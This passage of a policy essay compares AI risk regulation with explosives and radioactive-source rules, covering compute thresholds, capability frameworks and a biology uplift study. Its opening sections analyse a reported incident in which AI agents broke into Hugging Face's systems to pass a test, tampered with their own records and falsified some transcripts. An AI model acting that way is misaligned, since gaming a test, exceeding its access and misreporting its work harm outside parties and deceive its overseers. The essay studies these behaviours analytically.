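Weak safeguards explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried, since nobody at OpenAI had told them to. An ordinary program with the same access and the same faulty task would have reported an error or run until its time was up. The two explanations complement each other but lead to different repairs. If weak safeguards were the whole problem, OpenAI could fix it by removing the impossible tasks, separating the agents properly and responding to alarms. If the agents' pursuit of a passing score also contributed, those repairs are still necessary, but the next agents may find another gap. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) attributes the second view to researchers, who warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

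How much each cause contributed is still unknown. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

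### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The best-known objection to the agency-based argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In their 2019 Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because their ancestors competed to survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve that way, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason to expect the same instinct in them, however intelligent they become.

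Bostrom agrees with most of this. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care about any of the things evolution taught animals to care about, and he gave this as a reason to expect its goals to be strange. His argument depends only on a system having a goal and facing an obstacle. An instinct to dominate would add to the trouble, but the finance program chooses 3 a.m. even without such an instinct.

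The July incident supports LeCun and Zador's premise, but it also shows that a system can be dangerous without a drive to dominate. The investigators found little sign of hostility to people, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". About 700 agents still broke into a company's systems to pass a test. The absence of a drive to dominate may nevertheless limit the harm. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, some of them waited, whereas an agent seeking power would presumably have reacted differently. One incident is not enough to tell whether more capable agents would behave as mildly.

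### Lessons from ape language research

A more technical objection is that the evidence is weak. In the 1970s, researchers who tried to teach apes human language announced remarkable successes, many of which did not survive closer inspection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) found that those researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. It sees the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and urges those studying AI to avoid them. Its twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so they were not hostile to the subject.

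Part of the complaint does not apply to the Hugging Face incident. Sceptics could dismiss many earlier examples as artificial, because researchers had written a scenario and watched a model misbehave in it. In this incident, nobody wrote the attack into the scenario, and the attack had a real victim. The investigators also believed they had records of a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board for the period, which is far more evidence than a few striking stories.

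The critics still have a strong case against attributing human traits to the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as excited, reluctant and altruistic, and they rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning. A language model learns to write from people, so "OH MY GOD!" in a transcript is poor evidence of excitement. The investigators also had too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading and may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

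There was no control group either. To find out how much the impossible tasks mattered, OpenAI could run the same models on tasks that all have solutions and count how many agents still try to cheat. Without such a comparison, the incident shows what these agents did under one set of conditions but little about how they tend to behave in others.

The break-in isn't a clear case of scheming in the critics' sense, either. The agents were deceptive, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an effort to deceive the people running the test. At least 20 percent of the agents in the main sample showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, apparently made as experiments. A regulator could treat the break-in as extremely serious and still agree that research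 on scheming needs better methods.

### Whether "goal" is only a convenient description

A third objection is that programs do not have goals at all. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, uses chess to argue this. People define the game, the possible moves and the method for searching through them, so the goal of winning belongs to the people. On this view, anyone who talks about a program's goal is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

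Describing a program as having goals can be useful even if the description is only a convenience. If treating the finance program as though it wanted to move the money correctly predicts that it will split the transfers, the bank should plan for split transfers, whether or not the program really wants anything. Omohundro's argument was always partly about such behaviour, since the theorem he relies on concludes that a consistent agent acts as if it were maximising something.

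The 2018 post also assumes that people set the boundaries of the search. A chess program cannot leave the board because it can only make chess moves. The agents in July had tools for running code, and OpenAI had not listed in advance everything they might do with them. They ended up inside another company's network, far outside any search their developers had laid out. Given the evidence from 2026, this version of the objection no longer holds for agents of that kind, although it still holds for chess programs.

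The objection does show that the word "goal" is imprecise when someone asks which goal a system has. An agent in the July tests might have been trying to pass its own task, to help the other agents, or to do whatever the latest message asked. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and the investigators thought the agents might have taken requests from others as instructions. All of these descriptions fit most of what happened, but they lead to different predictions about the next test. An agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice a run that could still succeed, while one that cared about the group might. One agent in the tests, which had much of its budget left, at first worried that ending its run would give up its own chance, but agreed to end it after others urged it to.

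## How explosives and radioactive material are regulated

Officials regulate explosives and radioactive sources according to what the material is and how much of it there is, since the material has no goals to investigate. In the United States, a quarry company that wants to keep 1,000 pounds of explosives on site and a hospital that treats cancer with a cobalt source must both classify what they hold, get a licence, put their staff through background checks, store the material properly, keep records and report any loss. Both can also expect inspections.

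### Classifying an explosive

Federal explosives law is chapter 40 of title 18 of the United States Code. The detailed rules are in Part 555 of title 27 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces them. ATF publishes a list of explosive materials and updates it at least once a year, so a quarry can usually look up its product.

For storage, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) divides explosive materials into three classes. High explosives, such as dynamite, can detonate in the open when set off by a blasting cap. Low explosives, such as black powder, burn very fast instead of detonating. Blasting agents, which include many mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, are too insensitive for a standard blasting cap to set off in the open.

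A truck carrying the same product to the quarry comes under a different scheme, which a United Nations committee of experts maintains for dangerous goods of every kind. A fact sheet from WNTI (2001), an industry body for nuclear transport, covers the history of this scheme and its sister rules for radioactive cargo. Explosives are Class 1 and have six divisions:

| Division | Main danger | Typical example |
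|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Almost the whole load explodes at once | Dynamite |
| 1.2 | Flying fragments, but no mass explosion | Some military ammunition |
| 1.3 | Fire, with at most a minor blast or minor fragments | Large display fireworks |
| 1.4 | Small hazard, mostly confined to the package | Small-arms cartridges |
| 1.5 | Could explode as a mass, but very hard to set off | Some blasting agents |
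| 1.6 | Extremely hard to set off, and no mass explosion | A few specialised munitions |

The division numbers describe the kind of harm to expect, which a firefighter arriving at a burning truck needs to know. They are not a ranking, since a load in Division 1.5 could explode all at once and a load in Division 1.4 could not. Testers examine the product in its packaging because a good box can stop one burning item from setting off the next. The same article can therefore belong to different divisions depending on its packaging.

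Some explosives are exempt from most of the federal rules. For example, the owner of an antique musket can buy up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder for sport without a federal permit.

### The licence and the background check

Until 2002, people who bought and used explosives within their home state did not need a federal permit. Congress changed this after the attacks of September 2001 by passing the Safe Explosives Act. The Federal Register's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003) says the Act's main purpose is to tighten security by requiring a licence or permit from everyone who wants explosives, "even for limited use". According to ATF's *What changes were brought about by the Safe Explosives Act?*, the requirement applies to anyone who wants to receive or transport them.

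The quarry company has to name its "responsible persons", roughly the people who direct its policy on explosives, and every employee who will handle the material. According to ATF's *Background checks and clearances*, officials check each of them against a list of prohibited persons. The list includes people with serious criminal convictions and, as ATF's *Questions and Answers* explains, people under indictment. ATF sends a letter of clearance for anyone who passes. If someone fails, ATF must give the employer and the person specific information and tell them how to appeal.

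This system had serious problems soon after it began. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that 31 percent of the employees whose records it reviewed were still listed as "pending" after an average of 299 days. ATF never finished investigating almost 300 other people after the FBI's automated check raised a question it could not resolve. ATF had also been slow to decide requests from people it had barred, and had not adequately trained its inspectors in explosives products.

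The failure was in the part of the regime that assesses people, not in its assessment of how powerful dynamite is. Assessing people takes staff and time, and there is no formula for it. A check that is pending for ten months protects nobody if the employee is already handling explosives, and if the employee has to wait for the result, it keeps an honest worker from doing the job.

The problem seems to have eased but not gone away. The Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), a trade body, complains that officials process applications by hand and that checks can take up to six months. IME has an interest in faster clearance, but its complaint fits what government inspectors found. It thinks electronic forms could halve the processing time. Its list of priorities also includes letting workers carry their clearance from one employer to the next.

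### How far the explosives must be from a house

The quarry must keep its explosives in a locked magazine, a building or container that meets federal construction standards. The federal storage rules, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, exempt explosives that are being manufactured, handled as part of the work, used, or taken to a place of storage or use. An outdoor magazine must stand a minimum distance from houses, roads, railways and other magazines.

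The distance depends on the quantity, but it does not grow in proportion. Picture a charge and everything around it at twice the size. The larger charge is twice as long, twice as wide and twice as tall, so it has eight times the mass. The blast has the same pattern on a doubled scale, so the pressure that hit a house 400 feet from the small charge now hits a house 800 feet from the large one. In symbols, the safe distance is

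d = k × W^(1/3)

where W is the weight of explosive and k is a constant that depends on how much damage the regulator will tolerate. Eight times the weight needs twice the distance, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Doubling the weight increases the distance by only 26 percent.

ATF's *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials* follows this rule closely for small and medium stores. If a barricade, such as an earth bank, stands between the magazine and an inhabited building, the minimum distances are 200 feet for 125 pounds, 400 feet for 1,000 pounds and 800 feet for 8,000 pounds. Each eightfold increase in weight doubles the distance. With weight in pounds and distance in feet, setting k to 40 gives every barricaded distance for inhabited buildings up to 10,000 pounds to within 5 feet.

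Above that weight the table is more lenient than the formula. A store of 2,000 pounds needs 505 feet, so under the formula 16,000 pounds would need about 1,010 feet, but the table requires only 900. For 300,000 pounds, the largest quantity listed, the table requires 2,275 feet and the formula gives nearly 2,700. The rule's general shape comes from physics, but the people who chose the actual numbers were mostly sellers of explosives. The table began as an industry standard in December 1910, and the Institute of Makers of Explosives last revised it in June 1991.

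The distances also depend on who is nearby and for how long, even though people cite this regime as the model of hazard-based regulation. The quarry's 1,000 pounds must be 400 feet from a house, 300 feet from a passenger railway or busy highway, 160 feet from a quiet public road and 36 feet from another magazine. Without a barricade, all of these distances double.

The company could reduce the required distance by splitting its stock, but only if the magazines were far enough apart. Two magazines with 1,000 pounds each would need to be only 400 feet from the nearest house if a barricaded gap of at least 36 feet separated them. ATF tells holders to combine the weights of magazines that are too close together, because an explosion in one could set off the other. If the gap were 20 feet, the law would therefore treat the two magazines as a single store of 2,000 pounds, which must be 505 feet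 from the house.

The rules also convert different products to pounds of explosives. A thousand ordinary blasting caps count as 1.5 pounds, and a thousand feet of the usual detonating cord counts as 9 pounds. These conversions let an inspector add up a mixed store and look up one number.

The trade body would like ATF to accept an alternative called IMESAFR, a computer method that estimates the risk to people around a particular site. This might well be more accurate, since the table treats a house with one occupant the same as a house with ten. But an inspector can check compliance with the table using a tape measure and a stock list, while a risk model depends on assumptions that the company would supply.

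### Records, transport, theft and inspection

The quarry must record the explosives it receives and uses, keep a daily summary of what goes in and out of each magazine, and keep its records for five years. It must check the magazines for break-ins at least once every seven days. If explosives go missing, it must tell ATF and the local police within 24 hours of discovering the loss.

Trucks carrying explosives must show the UN division on a placard. Under a rule that takes effect on 26 October 2026, companies that store explosives must also notify the local fire department every year, and again when they stop storing them. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Boom Biz Bureaucracy* (2025), a companion rule requires licence holders to report key personnel changes but no longer requires them to verify who accepts deliveries on their behalf.

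ATF generally inspects each explosives license or permit holder at least once every three years. A dishonest company could break many rules between inspections, but when inspectors come, they can count the boxes of explosives and check the total against the company's records.

### Grading a radioactive source

The hospital's cobalt source is harder to judge by size, because a capsule smaller than a thumb can kill. A better guide is its activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. The activity of strong sources is usually measured in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second. But two isotopes with the same activity can differ enormously in danger, because they emit radiation of different types and energies and behave differently in the body.

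The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna, therefore compares each source with a dangerous amount of the same isotope. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* calls this amount D. To calculate it, the agency imagined what might happen to a source that nobody was controlling:

- Someone holds it in a hand for an hour, carries it in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days to weeks in the same room.
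- A fire, an explosion or a person scatters the material, and people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin.

For each isotope, the agency calculated how much activity could kill or permanently injure someone in each group of scenarios, then set D to the smaller figure. The calculation uses known effects of radiation on tissue, such as a limit for bone marrow of 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) within two days. D is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so a dangerous tritium source needs almost 67,000 times as much activity. The IAEA's *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006) gives values for over 400 isotopes.

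Dividing a source's activity A by D gives a plain number that means the same thing for every isotope. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by this ratio:

| Category | A/D | What the unshielded source could do | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably kill someone close by within minutes to an hour | Radiotherapy machines, industrial sterilisers |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Possibly kill someone close by over hours to days | Photographing the inside of welds |
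| 3 | 1 to 10 | Permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours; death unlikely | High-activity industrial gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Permanent injury very unlikely | Bone scanners, static eliminators |
| 5 | Below 0.01 but above the exempt amount | No permanent injury | Small laboratory instruments |

Only two of the four boundaries between categories come fairly directly from biology. A ratio of 1 marks the point where a source becomes dangerous, and a ratio of 10 marks roughly where it can threaten life in a short time. The IAEA set the other two, at 1,000 and 0.01, using experience and professional judgement. It needed the upper boundary to separate very powerful sources from much weaker ones used inside patients.

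The IAEA also departed from the ratio for some sources. Certain small nuclear generators that supply electricity in remote places would be Category 2 by their ratio, but the IAEA puts all such generators in Category 1 because they are often unsupervised. It also moved some ytterbium sources used to photograph welds up a category because that trade had had so many accidents. With these changes, the categories reflect exposure and human behaviour as well as the physics of the source.

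Specialists took seven years to settle the five-step scale, even with a century of knowledge about radiation to work from. The work followed a 1998 conference in Dijon. The IAEA published a first version, *Categorization of Radiation Sources*, in 2000, replaced it with *Categorization of radioactive sources* in 2003, and issued the present guide in 2005.

### Three sources, from a hospital to a hallway

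A typical cobalt-60 source in a radiotherapy machine has an activity of about 150 TBq. Dividing this by the D value of 0.03 TBq gives a ratio of about 5,000, well within Category 1. Without shielding, this source could kill a person standing next to it within minutes.

Factories use caesium-137 gauges to measure how full a tank is without opening it. A typical gauge contains 0.19 TBq, and the D value for caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq, so the ratio of activity to D is 1.9, which puts the gauge in Category 3. Someone who found the capsule and carried it in a pocket could lose tissue or worse, but a passer-by would not be harmed.

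A household smoke detector usually contains around 37,000 becquerels (0.000000037 TBq) of americium-241. Dividing that by the D value of 0.06 TBq gives a ratio of about 0.0000006, which is roughly 1/16,000 of the upper limit for Category 5. A householder in the United States does not need a licence to own a smoke detector, but the manufacturer needs one because it handles americium in bulk.

The radiotherapy source is about eight billion times as dangerous as the smoke detector on this scale, and both are useful. A rule for "radioactive objects" that ignored quantity would either require extensive paperwork for every smoke detector or leave the radiotherapy source almost unregulated.

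When sources sit close together, the regulator can add up their ratios. In the IAEA's notation, the total for a group is

Σ (Aₙ / Dₙ)

where Aₙ is the combined activity of all the sources of isotope n, and Dₙ is the dangerous amount of that isotope. Take a storeroom with four of the caesium gauges. Their ratios add up to 4 × 1.9 = 7.6, so the room as a whole is still Category 3. If the factory adds one cobalt-60 gauge that also has 0.19 TBq, its ratio is 0.19 ÷ 0.03 = 6.3. The total rises to 13.9 and the room becomes Category 2, although nothing in it is above Category 3 on its own.

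Addition makes sense here because someone in the room could receive radiation from all the gauges at once. Doubling the caesium doubles the ratio, whereas doubling the dynamite increases the safety distance by about a quarter. Regulators had to learn the rule for each material separately, and applying one to the other would have given bad results. The IAEA still leaves room for judgement, as sources that workers are assembling in a factory may need different treatment from sources in use.

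### What a hospital must do, and what happens if it walks away

The IAEA's guide is advice that governments turn into national law, and its *Model Regulations for the Use of Radiation Sources* (2025) offers them a text to adapt. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state under an agreement with it licenses the hospital. The NRC's *Categories of radiation sources* describes the same five levels.

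The hospital's duties depend on the source's category. For Categories 1 and 2, it must run background checks, including fingerprinting, on anyone who will have unescorted access, and monitor the area for intruders. It must also report transfers of the source to a national tracking system by the end of the next working day. The IAEA's guide recommends that every country keep a register of sources in at least these two categories and consider adding Category 3.

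Before such a source crosses a border, the exporting government should notify the importing one. For both categories, the importing government should agree only if the buyer has permission to own the source and the country can oversee it. How strong the packaging must be depends on its contents, and the strongest types must survive severe accidents. The IAEA considered using the activity limits from its transport rules to rank sources in general, but decided against it because those limits were set for a different purpose.

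The duty to report a loss also depends on the isotope and the amount. A schedule to Northern Ireland's radiation regulations, *Quantities and concentrations of radionuclides*, lists separate threshold amounts for notifying the authorities of a source and for reporting a problem with it.

These controls depend on an owner who remains responsible. A radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved out of its old building and left a caesium-137 machine behind without telling the licensing authority. In 1987 two men took the machine apart for scrap, and the glowing powder inside passed between families and friends. Four people died. The source's activity was about 51 TBq, giving a ratio of 510. The ratio alone would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA's guide puts radiotherapy machines in Category 1 because of how they are used.

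Workers also had to demolish houses and remove contaminated soil, harm that the ratio leaves out. The IAEA does not count clean-up costs, because they vary by country, or wider economic and social damage, because it had no agreed way to measure it. It also leaves later cancers out of the calculation of D, reasoning that bigger sources will generally cause more of them anyway. These choices are reasonable, but a source that the scale ranks as unlikely to kill many people could still do enormous harm to a city.

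### Grading a whole nuclear facility

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, uses the IAEA's categories for individual sources, as its Department of Energy's *Categorization of Radioactive Sealed Sources* sets out. For whole facilities it has another scale, based on how far the consequences of an accident could reach before anyone takes credit for safety equipment:

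- Hazard Category 1: significant consequences beyond the site boundary. Large reactors are the main example.
- Hazard Category 2: significant consequences across the site, but not beyond it.
- Hazard Category 3: significant consequences only close to the accident.

Most facilities other than reactors are categorized by how much of each radioactive isotope they hold. The department publishes a threshold for each isotope, and staff divide each amount by its threshold and add the results. If the total using the Category 2 thresholds is at least 1, the facility is in Category 2. A facility below Category 3 does not need the detailed safety analysis that the others must write and get approved.

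The rules for explosives and radioactive material both add together the quantities that a single accident could involve. A laboratory can divide a building into segments and grade each separately if no one accident could release radioactive material from more than one segment. Explosives rules similarly let a company treat two well-separated magazines as two stores.

### Why these regimes work, as far as they do

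The regimes depend first of all on a measure that is stable or changes predictably. A pound of dynamite has about the same explosive power wherever it is and whoever owns it. The hospital's cobalt loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so a source that starts at 150 TBq will take about 12 years to drop out of Category 1 by its ratio. The hospital can calculate that date on the day the source arrives.

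Regulators can move slowly because the measure is stable. WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) reports that the IAEA began reviewing its rules on radioactive transport in November 2021 and published the new edition in December 2025. Taking four years was acceptable because the properties of caesium did not change in the meantime. The explosives table has not changed since 1991, and this has not made quarries less safe.

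Regulators also know roughly how the quantity of material relates to harm, so their thresholds need not be arbitrary. For explosives, the cube-root rule lets them predict the damage a store would cause if it exploded. For radioactive sources, they know the doses that destroy tissue and can calculate how much material would deliver them. This knowledge came partly from tests and partly from accidents that injured people. Where it is incomplete, the IAEA's guide openly relies on judgement.

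Dangerous quantities of radioactive material are also fairly hard to get. Making a strong cobalt source takes a nuclear reactor, so officials have few suppliers to watch, and the source can't be copied once it is made. Weapons-usable material is scarcer still and has its own international accounting system.

Controlling access works less well for explosives than for radioactive material. Timothy McVeigh made most of his bomb from ammonium nitrate fertiliser and killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Licensing dynamite sales does little to stop someone who can mix a substitute from materials that many people buy for legitimate uses.

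Radioactive material also emits radiation that detectors can pick up, which helps regulators find it. In a review of transport incidents in the United Kingdom during 2006, Hughes and Harvey counted six discoveries of radioactive material in shipments that were supposed to contain none, including two that people had illegally sent by post. These discoveries show that detection works some of the time, but not how many packages got through, and heavy shielding can hide a source. Explosives don't emit a similar signal, so federal law requires manufacturers of plastic explosives to add a chemical that detectors can pick up.

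Finally, the regimes exempt trivial amounts. Millions of people own smoke detectors that contain americium, and if each of them needed a licence, officials would have less time to oversee hospitals and the public would lose patience with the system. The exemption is safe because small amounts of americium are hard to combine into a large one. It would take about 1.6 million household detectors to reach the amount the IAEA considers dangerous, and anyone buying that many would attract attention long before they had enough.

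## Measuring how dangerous a model is

An inspector at a quarry can weigh the explosives and look up how far they must be from a house. Someone grading a radioactive source can divide its activity by the dangerous amount for that isotope. An AI regulator would need a similar number that can be measured before anyone gets hurt and that rises with the harm a model could do. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computing used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Developers also test what their models can do, which is more informative about harm but much harder to get right.

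### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model learns from text that its developer has split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

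training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 19 weeks to train the model. In practice they would take longer, because processors rarely sustain their rated speed.

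The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure as its threshold for reporting to the US government, but that order is no longer in force (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). The 400-billion-parameter model is well above the EU threshold but well below California's.

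Neither threshold comes from a calculation like the IAEA's for radioactive sources, which started from the dose that destroys tissue. Nobody knows how to calculate how many FLOP it takes to train a model that could kill someone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges this and describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what anyone can measure.

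### The same ability for less computing

Developers keep finding better ways to train models, so they can get more capability from a FLOP every year, while the power of a pound of dynamite stays the same. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A developer could then match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The second-year model would be as capable as the original but fall below the EU threshold.

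The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range makes a big difference to the example:

| Needed computing halves every | Fall per year | FLOP for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
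| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |

After two years at the slowest rate, a developer would still need slightly more computing to match the model than the amount that triggers the EU's presumption. At the fastest rate, the developer would need about an eighth of that amount.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can also reuse parts of existing models or train a new model on the output of a stronger one, which may give the resulting model similar abilities while keeping it below a threshold.

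A fixed compute threshold also catches more models over time, because developers keep using more compute for training. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. An EU office that expected to examine a handful of models could have to examine hundreds, many of them far behind the leading models by then. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable or lower it to catch equally capable models trained with less compute, but it cannot do both with a single threshold.

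### Computing that happens after training

The formula counts only the computing used in training, but a model can also use more computing when it answers a question, by writing out longer reasoning or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a certain problem on 5 percent of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, 60 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, with no increase in training compute.

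This matters more for some dangers than others. A program can check in seconds whether an attempt to break into a test computer has worked, so sixty attempts take little time. But a laboratory experiment might take a week to fail, so sixty in a row could take more than a year.

Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computing per answer. That hundredfold reduction would be enough to move a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's. The figures are illustrative, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that returns from extra computing per answer eventually flatten, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. The paper also explains that lawmakers can't easily fix the threshold by counting this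 computing too, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

### The argument over compute thresholds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who in 2024 called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler replied the same year that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agreed that training compute is a crude proxy for danger, and proposed using it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which precautions it needed.

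Their case for the filter is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts but can test the model only once it is finished. A cloud company that rents out the processors can confirm the figure without learning trade secrets. Because computing costs money, the threshold automatically exempts students and small firms.

This works well when the filter catches a harmless model, since the developer pays for some tests and the regulator can then leave the model alone. But nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the model causes harm. The filter therefore depends on the assumption that models that are cheap to train are safe, which becomes less reliable as training costs fall.

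The debate also bears on whether to count the computing that developers use to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler advised against it, partly because fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much computing as the main run. But they also reported that improvements made after the main run can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. For the model in the example, an extra 1 percent would leave the official total at about 3.6 × 10^25, while a fivefold improvement would make it perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. California and the EU both decided to count this computing anyway, but if these figures are right, doing so makes little difference, because later work can greatly improve a model while barely raising its total.

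Since then, lawmakers have kept compute thresholds but qualified them. The late version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that had taken more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53, which passed a year later, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. According to another Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology would advise on redefining the bill's scope as technology changed.

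The federal government has moved further from counting FLOP. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which a model qualifies by its score on classified tests of cyber ability. Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers looks stronger now than it did in 2024. But these tests only work on models that already exist, and regulators who want advance notice of a training run have not found a better measure than compute.

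### Grading what a model can do

The first draft of SB 1047, from February 2024, combined both kinds of measure. It used compute to determine which models were covered. The developer then had to consider whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale from a model that acted on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

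The draft is about as pure an example of the hazard-based framing as legislators have written. It covered AI agents whether or not they had goals. It also set a demanding standard by counting abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out. A developer that could rule out all of these capabilities would make a "positive safety determination", a term still used in the April text of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Later versions replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", which shifted the focus from a model's abilities to the harm it had caused or might cause.

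The leading developers use a similar idea in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that tie stronger precautions to greater abilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development.

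Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

These grades are ranks without a unit of measurement, which makes them more like the UN divisions for explosives than the A/D ratio for radioactive sources. A source with an A/D ratio of 20 is twice as dangerous as one with a ratio of 10, and the ratios of sources stored together can be added. Nobody can say how much worse CB-2 is than CB-1, or whether connecting two models just below High makes a High system.

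In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which link grades of danger to precautions and are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Each of the four biosafety levels has its own equipment and procedures. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for ones such as the Ebola virus. The scheme is useful because the rules already exist when a laboratory discovers that a microbe is deadly, so the laboratory doesn't have to negotiate precautions at that point.

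The comparison is weaker for assigning the grade. A scientist who orders a known virus can look up how to handle it, while a developer has to train a model first and then find out what it can do. A biosafety level also restricts who may enter the room. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that the developers' thresholds specify what the developer must do but barely address who else may get the dangerous ability.

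### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

Both companies' biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise. Researchers call this help "uplift", and the obvious way to measure it is to give the model to some beginners, withhold it from others and see which group does better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind.

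The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the ordinary internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

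In the main result, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, so these figures are not evidence that AI makes people worse at biology.

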